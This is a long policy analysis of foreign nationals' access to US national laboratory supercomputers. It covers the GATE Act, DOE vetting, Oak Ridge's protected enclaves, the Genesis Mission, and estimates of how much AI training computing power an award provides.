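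Tilden argued mainly that the laboratories differ. When Senator Tom Cotton introduced the GATE Act, his office's *Cotton, Colleagues* quoted him on the threat from foreign nationals in "our country's most sensitive labs", but the bill covers all 17 laboratories. Tilden separated the three weapons laboratories, which often do classified work, from the Office of Science laboratories, which lead in fundamental research. He named high-performance computing as one of the latter's fields and noted that they host thousands of researchers from around the world. A rule that suits a weapons laboratory such as Los Alamos may therefore be wrong for an Office of Science laboratory such as Argonne.

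Tilden also argued that bringing the world's most skilled scientists into the laboratories is "crucial to win the race on AI". The senators draw the opposite conclusion from the AI race. Tilden's view carries some weight because his office has to find the spies, and he would presumably get some of the blame if it missed one. Heinrich told the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee in his opening statement that international students earn 60 percent of American doctorates in computer science, which helps explain Tilden's view.

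Ison conceded more to the critics. He said the 1985 approach helped build the world's leading research system but "does not fully account for today's reality", because unclassified work can still be risky. DOE's answer is to concentrate controls where the risk is highest. Ison said this would avoid "undifferentiated, blanket prohibitions", which could harm American science. The department has also tested and begun using a new method of assessing the threat from individual foreign visitors.

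Both officials want the United States to train more of its own scientists. Ison also spoke of reducing DOE's dependence on talent from countries of risk, including China. In June 2024, under President Biden, a DOE spokesperson told Ambrose that the Senate's proposed ban would have "a significant impact on our national laboratories". The department still opposes a general ban, but in 2026 it mostly argues for keeping the power to decide case by case. DOE could use that power to admit far fewer Chinese researchers without changing its stated policy.

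The ban at the weapons laboratories suggests that a waiver clause in the GATE Act would preserve little of the present case-by-case review. Ison told the committee that citizens of the four covered foreign nations lost their access to those laboratories, except for three people who received waivers. He did not say how many people lost access, but three is a very small number for a system of individual waivers.

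Some of the assurances in the testimony are too broad. Tilden told Congress that all foreign nationals undergo indices checks, and Ison described the process in similar terms. But under the Department of Energy order in force when Ison spoke, a German logging in to run a non-sensitive simulation needed no such check. Ison also presented the risk matrix as an integral tool for fields such as AI, but researchers with user agreements at the open-science centres are exempt from the enhanced review that a match with the matrix would normally trigger.

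The case for individual review depends on how well DOE carries it out. Tilden acknowledged that thorough vetting and continuous monitoring would need much better oversight and coordination. Ison said DOE was reviewing its whole approach to research security after a critical report by the House select committee on China.

The choice of reviewer also matters. Puglisi pointed out that a collaboration can bring a researcher money, prestige or equipment without benefiting the United States. A Frontier project leader who badly needs a Chinese colleague's software can't judge neutrally whether to admit that colleague. The access order partly addresses this problem by giving counterintelligence officers a say that the laboratory can't overrule on its own.

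### The discrimination objection

Scientific societies, universities and civil-rights groups object to sorting people by birthplace or citizenship, even where it might improve security. They argue that neither is much help in predicting how a person will behave, and that such rules encourage suspicion of anyone with Chinese ancestry. Physics World reported that by 2019 some American university departments had dismissed Chinese nationals, and that Americans of Chinese origin had come under suspicion of spying. The Computing Research Association's *OSTP Releases Guidance to Federal Research Agencies* (2022) called the singling out of people of Chinese descent a continuing concern with research-security policy. Puglisi, who takes the threat from China as seriously as the senators do, also told them that the government must protect the rights of ethnic Chinese people in the United States.

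The Asian American Scholar Forum (2025) raised the issue again in November 2025 over the SAFE Research Act, a bill that would have denied federal research funding to scientists with certain foreign affiliations. Because the bill did not clearly define "affiliation", the forum warned of "arbitrary and biased enforcement". That criticism applies less well to the GATE Act, which concerns access to laboratories and relies on citizenship, a much clearer test that an official can check in a passport. The stronger objection to the GATE Act is that citizenship is the wrong test.

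Chinese nationals used the laboratories' user facilities more than 5,000 times in fiscal 2025, in person or remotely, according to DOE data in the June letter from Senator Mike Lee's office. If, for illustration, one visit or login in a hundred involved some misuse, a complete ban would have prevented about 50 cases and blocked about 4,950 legitimate uses. It would not have stopped an American user who was secretly working for a Chinese talent programme.

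A supporter of the ban could reply that 50 thefts might do more harm than 4,950 simulations do good. The senators' argument about compulsion also applies, because a researcher's excellent record does not show how she would respond to pressure from Beijing. The objection therefore works well against the claim that Chinese scientists are likely to be spies, but less well against the fear that some could become spies under pressure. To address that fear, defenders of individual review have to rely on reviewers' ability to estimate the pressure on each applicant.

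Citizenship and ethnicity are also different. Governments routinely treat citizens and foreigners differently, for instance when they issue visas or security clearances. The GATE Act would exempt Chinese Americans and green-card holders, although a public campaign against Chinese scientists might well affect how their colleagues treat them.

The objection about birthplace applies more strongly to DOE's present system than to the proposed ban. DOE vets the Canadian who left China as an infant more strictly because of his birthplace, but the GATE Act would not cover him. Tilden told Congress that DOE's security reviews of grants focus on individual behaviour and do not discriminate by race, colour or national origin, in line with Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Reviews of laboratory access, by contrast, begin with a person's country.

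The consequences are much less severe. The Canadian's birthplace means some paperwork and a delay of perhaps two months, while the ban would leave a Chinese citizen on a student visa without an account. But anyone who considers birthplace a poor guide to conduct should want DOE to change its order and Congress to drop the bill. DOE could, for example, use the long questionnaire only for people with a current tie to a country of risk, such as citizenship, a job or funding.

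### The White House strategy of August 2026

The administration's most recent statement on the subject is closer to DOE's position than to the senators'. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) promises to protect research without making it less productive, and credits NSPM-33 with keeping American research open while making it more secure. It does not propose closing the laboratories to any nationality, even though it lists high-performance supercomputing, including for AI, among the technologies critical to national security.

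Most of the planned measures would extend individual review. The White House wants agencies to agree on criteria for judging risk and to share what they find. It also wants automated vetting of research proposals, continuous monitoring of funded projects where appropriate, and more counterintelligence support for research centres. The only outright prohibition in this part of the strategy would stop agencies from funding fundamental research at high-risk organisations, including companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

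The strategy also calls for "attracting and retaining top-tier global talent" in fields critical to national security. Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) contrasted this with the 2025 National Security Strategy, which warned that the search for "global talent" undercut American workers. The White House science office did not immediately explain the change to Nextgov. On the day the strategy came out, the Pentagon asked 30 American academic institutions to review their foreign ties, so the change on talent did not mean a general relaxation of scrutiny.

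Supporters of a ban can find useful passages too. The White House does not say whether the global talent it wants includes scientists from China. Where it discusses access to government laboratories and computers, it asks agencies to open them to American companies for work that serves national security, and does not mention foreign users.

The administration also wants to reduce over-classification, because secrecy limits who can contribute. That fits awkwardly with Directive 189, which made classification the way to control sensitive research. If agencies classify less but still want more protection, they will have to rely more on vetting people and monitoring projects.

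### When the valuable thing is computing time

The 1985 argument is weak when applied to supercomputers because it assumes that research is valuable for its findings. Once the battery team publishes, anyone can use the findings without depriving anyone else, but when one group uses a node-hour, no other group can. Reading the paper also doesn't give anyone the team's experience of keeping a program running across thousands of nodes. Reagan's officials wrote about the "products" of research and the information it generates, which an agency can classify, unlike a node-hour.

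A Chinese team could publish everything it promised and still gain something from using Frontier that readers of its papers would not, so publication alone can't justify giving the team an account.

Directive 189 offers little support for open access to the machines, though defenders might argue that it protects the conduct of research too, including the use of instruments. The directive limits what agencies may do to research they fund, but it gives nobody a right to use a government machine, and the centres already have to choose among applicants.

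Supporters of open access have a better argument in NSPM-33, which covers the use of facilities as well as the results. The government can control computing time more easily than knowledge. Each award provides a limited number of node-hours for a described project, and Tilden told Congress that DOE can revoke access if the balance of risk and benefit changes. A laboratory can cut off an account that someone is using to design missiles, whether that person is in Shanghai or Ohio. On this view, laboratories should monitor what people run because computing time is valuable, and nationality is only one clue to where to look. This argument depends on staff being able to recognise a suspicious job.

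Concerns about the experience users gain are harder for defenders to answer, because DOE can't take that experience back. They can point out that China has the top-ranked machine on the TOP500 list, so Chinese scientists can learn to use very large computers at home. This argument is weaker for Iran and North Korea, which have nothing comparable. Defenders can also argue that a foreign student who learns on Perlmutter and then stays in the United States brings the skill to American research. That is a good reason to give the doctoral student in Ohio access, but it is weak for a team that logs in from Beijing and has no plans to move. To defend access for that team, they have to rely on the scientific value of its project.

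The directive does not cover proprietary research, so it does not help foreign nationals who work on a company's private project on Lux.

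## The case for restricting the work instead of the person

A nationality ban and DOE's present vetting both base access on who the applicant is. A third approach is to keep the computing centres international but restrict particular projects, data, trained models or amounts of computing time. A related approach restricts access by employer rather than nationality.

Restricting the work addresses the senators' fear of compulsion better than vetting does. Vetting can't reveal a demand that Chinese intelligence has yet to make, but if a postdoc never had access to the data, she can't hand it over even under pressure. Controls on the work, such as NERSC's ban on military uses, also apply to Americans.

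Most supporters of restricting the work instead of the person practise this approach without arguing for it. Ison came closest to a public argument when he called for concentrating controls where the risk is highest. But DOE still vets individuals, so it uses controls on the work in addition to vetting them.

| What is limited | Who holds this version | How far it applies to the computing centres |
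|---|---|---|
| Type of project | NERSC, through its ban on military uses | In force, but NERSC also relies on vetting |
| Data and software | Oak Ridge, through its security rules | In force; the wider view is only implied |
| Model weights | The Biden administration, in an export control since rescinded | Never aimed at the centres |
| Amount of computing | BIS, in its November 2026 rule on remote access | Probably none, since the rule concerns data centres abroad |
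| Home institution | DOE's counterintelligence directorate and the White House | Counts in vetting; the White House plan concerns funding |

Other DOE laboratories have similar policies. The *Appropriate Use Policy* of the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado generally permits foreign nationals to use the lab's supercomputers, but forbids any transaction that would violate export rules.

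### How Frontier holds open and restricted work

Oak Ridge has the most developed system. Fuson (2023), in *Scalable Protected Infrastructure (SPI)*, described three enclaves to the centre's users. The "open" enclave has its own small training machine and allows password logins. Frontier is in the "moderate" enclave, which requires a second form of identification, and the laboratory's export-control review sorts projects there into two categories. The "enhanced" enclave is for data under health-privacy law or ITAR, but its jobs also run on Frontier.

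| Level on Frontier | Export restrictions | Sharing with other projects | Long-term archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, category 1 | None | Allowed | Yes |
| Moderate, category 2 | Limited | Forbidden | No |
| Enhanced | ITAR or health-privacy rules | Forbidden | No |

Anyone whose work on the machines goes beyond fundamental research and public information must follow OLCF's *Rules of Use for Sensitive Data* (2024). "Sensitive" covers proprietary material as well as export-controlled code and data, so a company's unpublished turbine design qualifies even if no export rule restricts it. The owner of the information must ensure that everyone with access is authorised to see it.

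Users may process sensitive data only on the systems that OLCF has authorised for their project. They must keep it in storage set aside for the project and out of their home directories, which every system on the centre's network can reach. A file's owner can keep it private, share it with a group such as the project team, or open it to "the world", meaning every user, but OLCF forbids world access to sensitive files. Teams must erase these files within 30 days of no longer needing them, using software that overwrites the data. The centre discourages keeping sensitive data in its tape archive because it cannot be securely deleted there.

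The hardware is shared, and OLCF warns owners of sensitive data that foreign nationals may be on the system while the owners' code is running. A Chinese astrophysicist could simulate a supernova on one part of Frontier while an American manufacturer tests its turbine on another. OLCF configures the machine to restrict what each can access. A team that finds this unacceptable can request its own reservation, but OLCF charges for the full system for as long as the reservation lasts. OLCF counted 9,856 nodes on Frontier in late 2025, so it would charge about 237,000 node-hours for one day.

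These protections depend on users being careful. OLCF's general computing policy makes users responsible for setting access controls and does not guarantee that their data will be safe from being read, changed or deleted by another person if the system fails or is attacked. Each project on the ordinary system also has a directory for sharing files with other projects, which all users can open. Unless OLCF disables this directory for category 2 teams, a team member could copy a controlled file there by mistake.

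### The protected enclave

The enhanced enclave leaves less to the user. OLCF first designed it for the Million Veteran Program, which studies the genes and health records of American veterans. According to OLCF's *Scalable Protected Infrastructure (SPI)*, a protected job runs like this:

1. The user connects from an internet address that OLCF has approved, through login computers reserved for the enclave. The username works for one project only, so someone on three protected projects needs three.
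2. The user moves data in through separate transfer computers to a file system called Arx, which ordinary projects can't see.
3. The user submits the job to a separate queue. Frontier restarts the nodes it will use, with software that restricts connections and opens only Arx.
4. When the job ends, the nodes restart again, which clears anything left in memory.

Neither the login computers nor the nodes can reach the internet, and no project can span the protected and ordinary sides.

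Any Frontier node can switch into this mode. In OLCF's *Arx2 storage system gets a powerful upgrade* (2025), Oak Ridge storage engineer Gina Jaklic contrasts this with a small enclave that is "100% separate". A small separate machine would be easier to defend but couldn't run the largest jobs. In August 2025 engineers enlarged the storage from 18 to 32 petabytes, partly with equipment from a retired system. At the end of that year, two projects on Frontier were using protected patient data: the veterans' study and a National Cancer Institute collaboration that trains language models to classify pathology reports. OLCF says it is the only Office of Science facility that combines this level of security with this much computing power. To offer the same arrangement to projects at Berkeley or Argonne, DOE would have to build it there or send the work to Oak Ridge.

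Both sides use the same hardware and programming tools, so a flaw in the hardware or tools could affect both. A tampered program could also enter from the ordinary side. Some teams need the internet to build their programs, so OLCF may give them a partner project on ordinary Frontier, in a location that the protected side can read. The protected side can't write to that location, so data can't leak out through it.

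The enclave also can't stop an authorised member from stealing. Researchers need to take results out, and someone who can export a table of findings may be able to export other things. DOE would still have to vet the members, although they would be far fewer than Frontier's users.

For some data, restricting the work also excludes people by nationality. A team generally can't show ITAR data to a foreign colleague without the State Department's permission, so an ITAR project will tend to consist of Americans and green-card holders. Unlike under the GATE Act, though, a Chinese researcher shut out of that project could keep her account for another project.

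Oak Ridge restricts both the work and the person. Under its published policies, it refuses access to people from Iran and several other countries, even for open work.

### What the Genesis order requires

The Genesis Mission makes these questions more pressing because DOE is building it partly on machines that open-science users already share. President Trump started it on 24 November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which directed DOE to connect its supercomputers, secure cloud systems, scientific datasets and automated laboratories in an "American Science and Security Platform". Researchers would use the platform to train scientific foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) and build AI agents that test hypotheses.

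Trump told the Secretary of Energy to set procedures to ensure the "highest standards of vetting and authorization" for users and collaborators. People outside the federal government must also meet "uniform and stringent" rules for handling data, models and computing environments, including export-control, privacy and classification requirements. He named no nationality. He listed partnerships with user facilities among the acceptable ways to bring in outsiders, and asked his science adviser to identify opportunities for international collaboration "to the extent appropriate".

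The senators cite the mission as a reason to exclude Chinese nationals, but the Genesis order leaves that choice to DOE. DOE's access order, issued four months later, kept individual review. DOE evidently didn't think the highest standard of vetting meant refusing Chinese applicants, though a supporter of the ban could argue that it does. LawAI, an AI law research institute, notes that the Genesis order doesn't refer to any new or existing regulations, so DOE has a good deal of freedom in writing the rules.

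The vetting procedures also have no deadline, though Trump gave DOE 90 days to identify computing resources, 120 days to choose initial data and models, and 270 days to try to demonstrate a working platform. The yearly report to the president must cover user engagement, including student researchers, but DOE doesn't have to count foreign users or the people it turns away.

### What DOE has built since

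DOE's plans since then rely heavily on separating work by sensitivity. Its April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, describes a platform that will operate in open, restricted and classified settings and protect data and models at different levels. The platform should also support training models with up to a trillion parameters.

The American Science Cloud is a layer of software that connects the Office of Science's existing computers and networks. Lockwood explains that it has almost nothing to do with commercial cloud companies, despite its name. Congress provided $40 million for it, and the Genesis Mission adopted it a few months later. In the American Science Cloud's *Webinar Q&A*, its developers promise separate enclaves for data of different sensitivity. They will rate each resource for the kinds of data it can hold, and data providers will control who sees their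 data. This extends Oak Ridge's approach to many laboratories.

Access has been much narrower in practice. When DOE opened the platform to its first outside teams, American Science Cloud's *Getting Started* limited access to winners of first-phase Genesis awards whom DOE had also approved to use its gateway to AI models. Resources go to a project, and its leader approves the members, who must separately apply for access to the platform. The instructions don't specify what reviewers check in those applications, and they set no condition on nationality.

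Users can sign in to the Genesis platform with an existing account from the Argonne or Oak Ridge computing centre. A foreign researcher with such an account has passed DOE's vetting at that laboratory, but it is unclear whether this is enough for Genesis. If it is, the "highest standards" are no stricter than the ordinary ones. DOE's overview, *The Genesis Mission Platform*, doesn't state who may use the platform, and DOE could clarify this by publishing the criteria.

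| Machine | Role in Genesis | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Simulation and AI for Genesis research | Open-science projects |
| Frontier | Among the first systems connected to the American Science Cloud | Open-science and restricted projects |
| Lux | Half of its time | Paying customers, AMD and its partners |
| Discovery | Core system, due in 2028 | Open-science projects, if it follows Frontier |
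| Equinox and Solstice | AI systems for Genesis at Argonne | Not yet clear |

ALCF's *Genesis Mission* describes Aurora as a resource for both the mission and open science, and Equinox and Solstice as still in early development. ORNL's *The Genesis Mission* lists Lux and Discovery as core systems. The information about Frontier's role comes from Citizen Portal's summary of an interview.

Genesis shares Aurora and Frontier with open science, which gives DOE a practical reason to control access by project. Barring Chinese nationals from whole machines to keep them away from Genesis would also end their open-science work there. DOE could instead refuse them membership of particular Genesis projects and leave their other accounts alone. The senators could reply that the sharing itself worries them, because if the separation between projects failed, Genesis would be exposed to everyone else on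 the machine. That reply is weaker for Genesis work that runs inside something like Oak Ridge's protected enclave than for work that relies on file permissions.

### Gil's account of the first year

Darío Gil runs the Genesis Mission and is also DOE's under secretary for science. Interviewed for the mission's first anniversary, he said that a lack of money was limiting its impact (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). About 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had promised $2.5 billion, partly as computing time and access to models. The mission's consortium had grown from about 40 organisations in July 2026 to around 70. But both chambers of Congress had rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office, and the Senate's draft offered about $468 million for Genesis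 work.

Gil also told Wilkinson that preparing old datasets for AI still needed a "huge amount of effort". Preparation is the natural time to decide how sensitive a dataset is, because someone already has to examine and label it. If budgets stay tight, DOE may be tempted to rush that decision.

The Genesis Mission's chief described his aim as an "Internet of Science" in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). A network that links many laboratories would make DOE's data labels matter more, because a dataset wrongly marked as open at one site could become available at all of them.

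DOE's fact sheet includes "international stakeholders" among those the infrastructure should eventually serve, but names no country. According to CSIS's *Can AI Accelerate Scientific Discovery?*, Gil has discussed "allied collaboration", which suggests he has friendly governments in mind. Access would then be narrower than it is now, since the computing centres' programmes accept proposals from any country.

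### Restricting institutions

DOE could also screen applicants by employer instead of nationality. It already does this to some extent through its list of organisations of concern, though working for a listed organisation doesn't automatically disqualify an applicant.

The White House's planned funding ban for high-risk organisations would make the consequences automatic, and the SAFE Research Act would have done the same for scientists with certain foreign affiliations. Both concern funding, so they might not apply to a team that pays its own scientists and asks only for time on Frontier. Congress or the White House could change that by counting computing time as government support, as NSPM-33 does for disclosure.

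Other programmes restrict leadership to institutions in the United States. ACCESS, which allocates time on academic supercomputers with National Science Foundation support, announced in its *Important update* (2025) that project leaders must belong to a US-based institution, but it did not cancel existing awards. A Department of Energy call for new Genesis teams was open to accredited US colleges and universities, national laboratories, nonprofits and companies.

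A rule like ACCESS's would exclude different people than the GATE Act would. Giuseppe Barca's group in Melbourne could no longer lead a project on Frontier, even though Australia is a close US ally. A Chinese doctoral student in Ohio could continue working, because her professor's university is American. Refusing everyone employed by a blacklisted organisation would address the senators' concerns more closely. It would exclude an Italian professor at Harbin Institute of Technology but not a Chinese scientist at an ordinary hospital in Munich.

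But an employer-based rule does little about compulsion, since Chinese intelligence can also pressure someone at a respectable university. It also treats everyone at a large institution alike. Harbin employs people who have nothing to do with weapons, and a weapons researcher could take a second post at an unlisted university and apply from there. DOE's questionnaire helps with that problem by asking for a ten-year work history, which again means vetting the person.

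### Limits on computing time and model weights

Limits on computing time would be easy to enforce, because the centres already count every node-hour. DOE could require extra review for any AI project above a certain size, or cap the time that teams from some institutions receive. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to danger. A huge climate model is of little use to a weapons programme, while a much smaller model trained on viruses might be useful to one.

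President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models, but only 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. At Frontier's mixed-precision test speed, 10^23 operations would take the whole machine about two and a half hours. A limit that low would cover many harmless biology projects, but could miss a team that downloads a model and adapts it with far less computing.

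Controls on weights protect the finished model more directly. A centre can keep the weights on its own machine and let collaborators query the model without copying it. ALCF already runs an inference service that gives researchers access to language models. The service wasn't designed to keep weights from foreign nationals, but a centre could use the same arrangement to do so. A user could still collect enough answers to train an imitation, so the centre would have to watch for unusually heavy use.

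Such controls make sense only for models that the team doesn't plan to release. DOE launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative in August 2026, according to the department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025). If "open" means, as it usually does, that anyone can download the weights, keeping a Chinese team member from copying them would delay access by a few months at most.

### Who would classify an AI project?

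Under the present rules, the people who want to run a project mostly decide whether its work is sensitive. OLCF makes the owners of information responsible for categorising it, and holds project leaders "strictly responsible" for knowing whether their work produces export-controlled or prohibited information. Prohibited work includes the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laboratory's export staff check the project's description before it starts. This works fairly well for a turbine simulation, because engineers know beforehand what the code does. The team building an AI model knows its purpose, its training data and roughly its size, but may have to test the model to find out what it can do.

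Suppose a team trains a model on Frontier to design enzymes that break down plastic. The training data are public, the team intends to publish the weights, and the reviewers put the project in category 1. One member is a Chinese doctoral student with an approved account, and another works in Lyon. Four months later, a test shows that the model can also redesign toxins so that the usual safety screening misses them.

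The leader has promised to report any change of scope, but the scope hasn't changed. A cautious leader would tell OLCF anyway, but another might reasonably conclude that research on recycling isn't weapons design and carry on.

If OLCF learns of the result, it can move later work into the protected enclave. No project can span the open and protected environments, so the team would need a new protected project and new usernames. Moving the work wouldn't recover the copy of the weights that the colleague in Lyon downloaded in the third month, or settle whether the Chinese student may stay on the team. BIS has rescinded the export category for model weights, so unless another control applies, the laboratory would have to decide for itself whom to trust.

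Export law could even penalise caution. As long as the team plans to publish the weights, the fundamental-research exclusion covers them. If the team decides that they are too dangerous to release, the exclusion may no longer apply, and the leader might then need a licence to share them with the Lyon colleague. That is probably the right result for a dangerous model, but it gives a leader who wants to avoid applying for a licence a reason not to check carefully whether the model is dangerous.

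DOE could reduce these problems by classifying AI projects more than once. When a team applies, reviewers could check the project's subject against the risk matrix, whatever its members' nationalities. Users of the centres are currently exempt from the enhanced review that a match can trigger. Projects in a few fields, such as toxin or virus design, could start in the protected enclave. Other projects could start outside it, but their teams would agree to keep the model's weights at the centre until someone has tested the model.

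The project leader wants to publish, so someone else should do the testing. Export officers may not know how to test a biological model, but another national laboratory could do it, or a small group that serves all three centres. Testing would take time and money even for projects that prove harmless, and testers can find only the abilities they think to look for. Someone could also adapt a released model to do things it couldn't do when it was tested.

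## What a user account can transfer

The senators who want a ban fear that Chinese users will hand over whatever they learn at a laboratory. Defenders of open access reply that the results will appear in journals anyway. A user could obtain five different things through an account, and each argument applies to some of them more than others.

| What could leave | What an ordinary user can reach | Would publication release it? |
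|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | The project's own node-hours | No |
| Trained models | The project's own weights, including unfinished versions | Sometimes |
| Controlled software | Programs that the project has approval to use | Rarely |
| Other users' data | Files whose owners have shared them | Often in part, after a delay |
| Experience of large jobs | Most of what there is to learn | Mostly |

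An ordinary user here is someone who has passed DOE's vetting, works on one open-science project and does not break into anything.

### Computing capacity

To compare an award with the training of a commercial AI model, node-hours have to become operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs:

operations = node-hours × 3,600 × accelerators per node × peak operations per second × utilisation

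The 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a real job achieves, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. For one million node-hours on Frontier, at 30 percent utilisation:

1,000,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 383 trillion × 0.30 ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 operations

Published figures support the inputs. OLCF lists four AMD MI250X accelerators per node. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) treats each accelerator as two processors with a half-precision peak of 191.5 trillion operations a second apiece, or 383 trillion per accelerator. It reports utilisation of 38 percent for a model with 22 billion parameters (weights), 36 percent for 175 billion and 32 percent for one trillion. So the assumed 30 percent is slightly low for an expert team and may be too high for a new one.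 At 38 percent, the same award would give 2.1 × 10^24 operations.

Aurora provides more computation per node-hour. *AERIS* (2025), which describes training a weather model on Aurora, reports that every node has six Intel GPUs, each with a half-precision peak of 458 trillion operations a second. If a team also reached 30 percent of peak on Aurora, which is an assumption, a million node-hours would come to about 3.0 × 10^24 operations.

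A million node-hours is a normal award. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* gives an expected range of 500,000 to 2 million on either machine for 2027. In the 2026 round, according to OLCF, 143 proposals requested about 141 million node-hours across three machines, an average of about a million per proposal, and 75 projects received time.

Commercial training runs are much bigger. The estimates below come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used to train AI models, except for the node-hours and the shares of Frontier, which assume 30 percent utilisation.

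| Training run | Operations | Frontier node-hours needed | Share of Frontier's yearly supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 600,000 | 0.7% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 13 million | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 23 million | 28% |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 39 million | 47% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 300 million | 3.7 years' worth |

The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 are rough because OpenAI has not published the details. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, was the largest training run for which Epoch AI had an estimate in 2026. Newer models have probably used more computing, since the amount used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. A typical award therefore provides at most a three-hundredth of the computing used in a leading run. Nobody could use one to train a rival to the best commercial models, or hide an attempt to do so.

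Chinese companies also have much more computing power at home than an award provides. In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model with roughly two-thirds of the operations in a typical award. Epoch AI estimates that ByteDance's Doubao-pro took 2.5 × 10^25 operations, about fifteen awards' worth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest. Epoch AI rates another of the biggest American sites at about 700,000 H100-equivalents. If the largest is at least that size, Horinger matches some 49,000 H100s or more. All of Frontier matches about 14,500 H100s, and a million node-hours is equivalent to having 175 H100s for a year.

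China can also get more American chips by other routes. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found a pattern in trade data consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. Unlike an award of supercomputer time, which expires, a smuggled chip stays in China for years.

These comparisons are about countries, and an individual may have access to much less computing than the country's leading companies. A Chinese university group or a scientist in Iran might have no other way to get 175 H100s for a year. The computing time is useful to them, but for the Chinese state it is probably the least valuable of the five.

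### Language models trained on Frontier and Aurora

The laboratories and their partners have already trained large language models on these machines, though mostly to learn how to do it.

| Team | Machine | Largest model | Accelerators | Efficiency | What the team published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Frontier | 1 trillion parameters, for ten steps | 1,536 | 32% of peak | Settings and methods |
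| Intel, 2026 | Aurora | 220 billion parameters, partly trained | 6,144 | About 90% scaling | Methods, including pseudocode |
| AuroraGPT | Aurora | 400 billion parameters or more, planned | Not given | Not given | Award description |

Dash's team, most of whom worked at Oak Ridge, wanted to find out how to divide a huge model among thousands of chips. They ran the trillion-parameter model for only ten steps and did not intend to finish training it, since that would have taken too long. The team estimated that training on 20 trillion tokens (the fragments of text a language model processes) would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, at roughly six operations per parameter per token. At the efficiency the team achieved, this would have taken all of Frontier about ten months.

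In the Intel study, *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) trained two small models from scratch on 4 trillion tokens each. One has 1.3 billion parameters. The other has 6.9 billion but is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it needed about as much computing as the first. By the six-operations rule, each took some 3 × 10^22 operations, or 2 percent of a million-node-hour award on Frontier. The larger model averaged 67.0 percent on nine standard tests. The Allen Institute for AI's public model with the same design averaged 68.5 percent after somewhat more training.

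The team then trained models of up to 220 billion parameters but stopped each after 100 billion tokens because it was testing scaling. Its 90 percent figure compares the speed per chip on about a tenth of Aurora with the speed per chip on 32 nodes, so it can't be used as the utilisation in the formula above.

All four authors work at Intel's Parallel Computing Lab in India, a country that has been on the sensitive countries list. Intel made Aurora's GPUs, which is a good reason for Argonne to want these researchers on the machine. It also means they knew the hardware before they had accounts.

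Argonne's own project, AuroraGPT, is the most ambitious of the three. Argonne National Laboratory reported an award of 770,000 Aurora node-hours for 2025. INCITE raised this to 3 million for 2026, well above the usual range (INCITE, 2026). At 30 percent utilisation, the 2026 award would give 8.9 × 10^24 operations, a little under half the estimate for GPT-4.

The AuroraGPT team plans models with 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more, trained on general text, computer code and scientific data. The whole award would be enough to train one conventional 400-billion-parameter model on about 3.7 trillion tokens, or nine per parameter. Dash's team cites research suggesting that models keep learning up to at least 20 tokens per parameter, so even this award would leave a model of that size undertrained. The same award could train a mixture-of-experts model of that size on more tokens.

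### Small awards and specialised models

The comparison with Grok 4 is reassuring only for general-purpose models. A specialised scientific model can be useful after far less training. Epoch AI searched for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none that a developer had disclosed. One ordinary award of computing time on Frontier is within a factor of six of 10^25 operations.

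Some useful models need much less computing. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026) describes a family of models of the brain's fine structure, trained on JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany. Training took 9.4 × 10^22 operations, not counting abandoned attempts. The same training would take about 57,000 node-hours on Frontier, and INCITE would probably send a team with so small a request to a smaller programme.

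The Biden administration's reporting threshold for biological models, since revoked, was 10^23 operations, or about 60,000 node-hours on Frontier. A dishonest member of a million-node-hour project could reach it by diverting 6 percent of the project's allocation. A careful project leader should notice the missing hours, but a busy one might accept the explanation that failed jobs had used them.

The 2026 awards already include several models of the kind that worries supporters of tighter controls:

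- **Genomes.** Azton Wells of Argonne has 400,000 Aurora node-hours for a model that can analyse whole chromosomes from every domain of life. At 30 percent utilisation that is 1.2 × 10^24 operations, twelve times Biden's threshold.
- **Proteins.** Rama Ranganathan of the University of Chicago has 550,000 Aurora node-hours to enlarge a model that designs proteins from written requests. Laboratory tests have shown that proteins from the existing version work as requested, including in living cells or organisms.
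- **Materials.** A University of Michigan team has a million Aurora node-hours for models that can screen millions of candidate materials, for uses such as batteries and electronics.
- **Nuclear energy.** A Princeton-led group will use 600,000 Frontier node-hours on a fast AI substitute for simulations of turbulence in fusion plasma. Another project simulates entire fission reactor cores, and its output could train a similar model.

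None of these is a weapons project, but the same skill might serve a different purpose, as with the enzyme model that can also redesign toxins. In those cases, a few hundred thousand node-hours could matter more than Grok 4's 300 million.

Several findings would weaken the concern, most importantly that the applicant could do the same work elsewhere. About 100 H100s could perform 10^23 operations in under six weeks at 30 percent utilisation, and a Chinese company or well-funded Chinese university can surely find 100 comparable chips. European researchers have JUPITER and Finland's LUMI, which has nearly 3,000 nodes with the same AMD accelerators as Frontier. Refusing an account would then somewhat inconvenience and delay the applicant, but would not prevent them from building the model. A researcher in North Korea is much less likely to have such alternatives.

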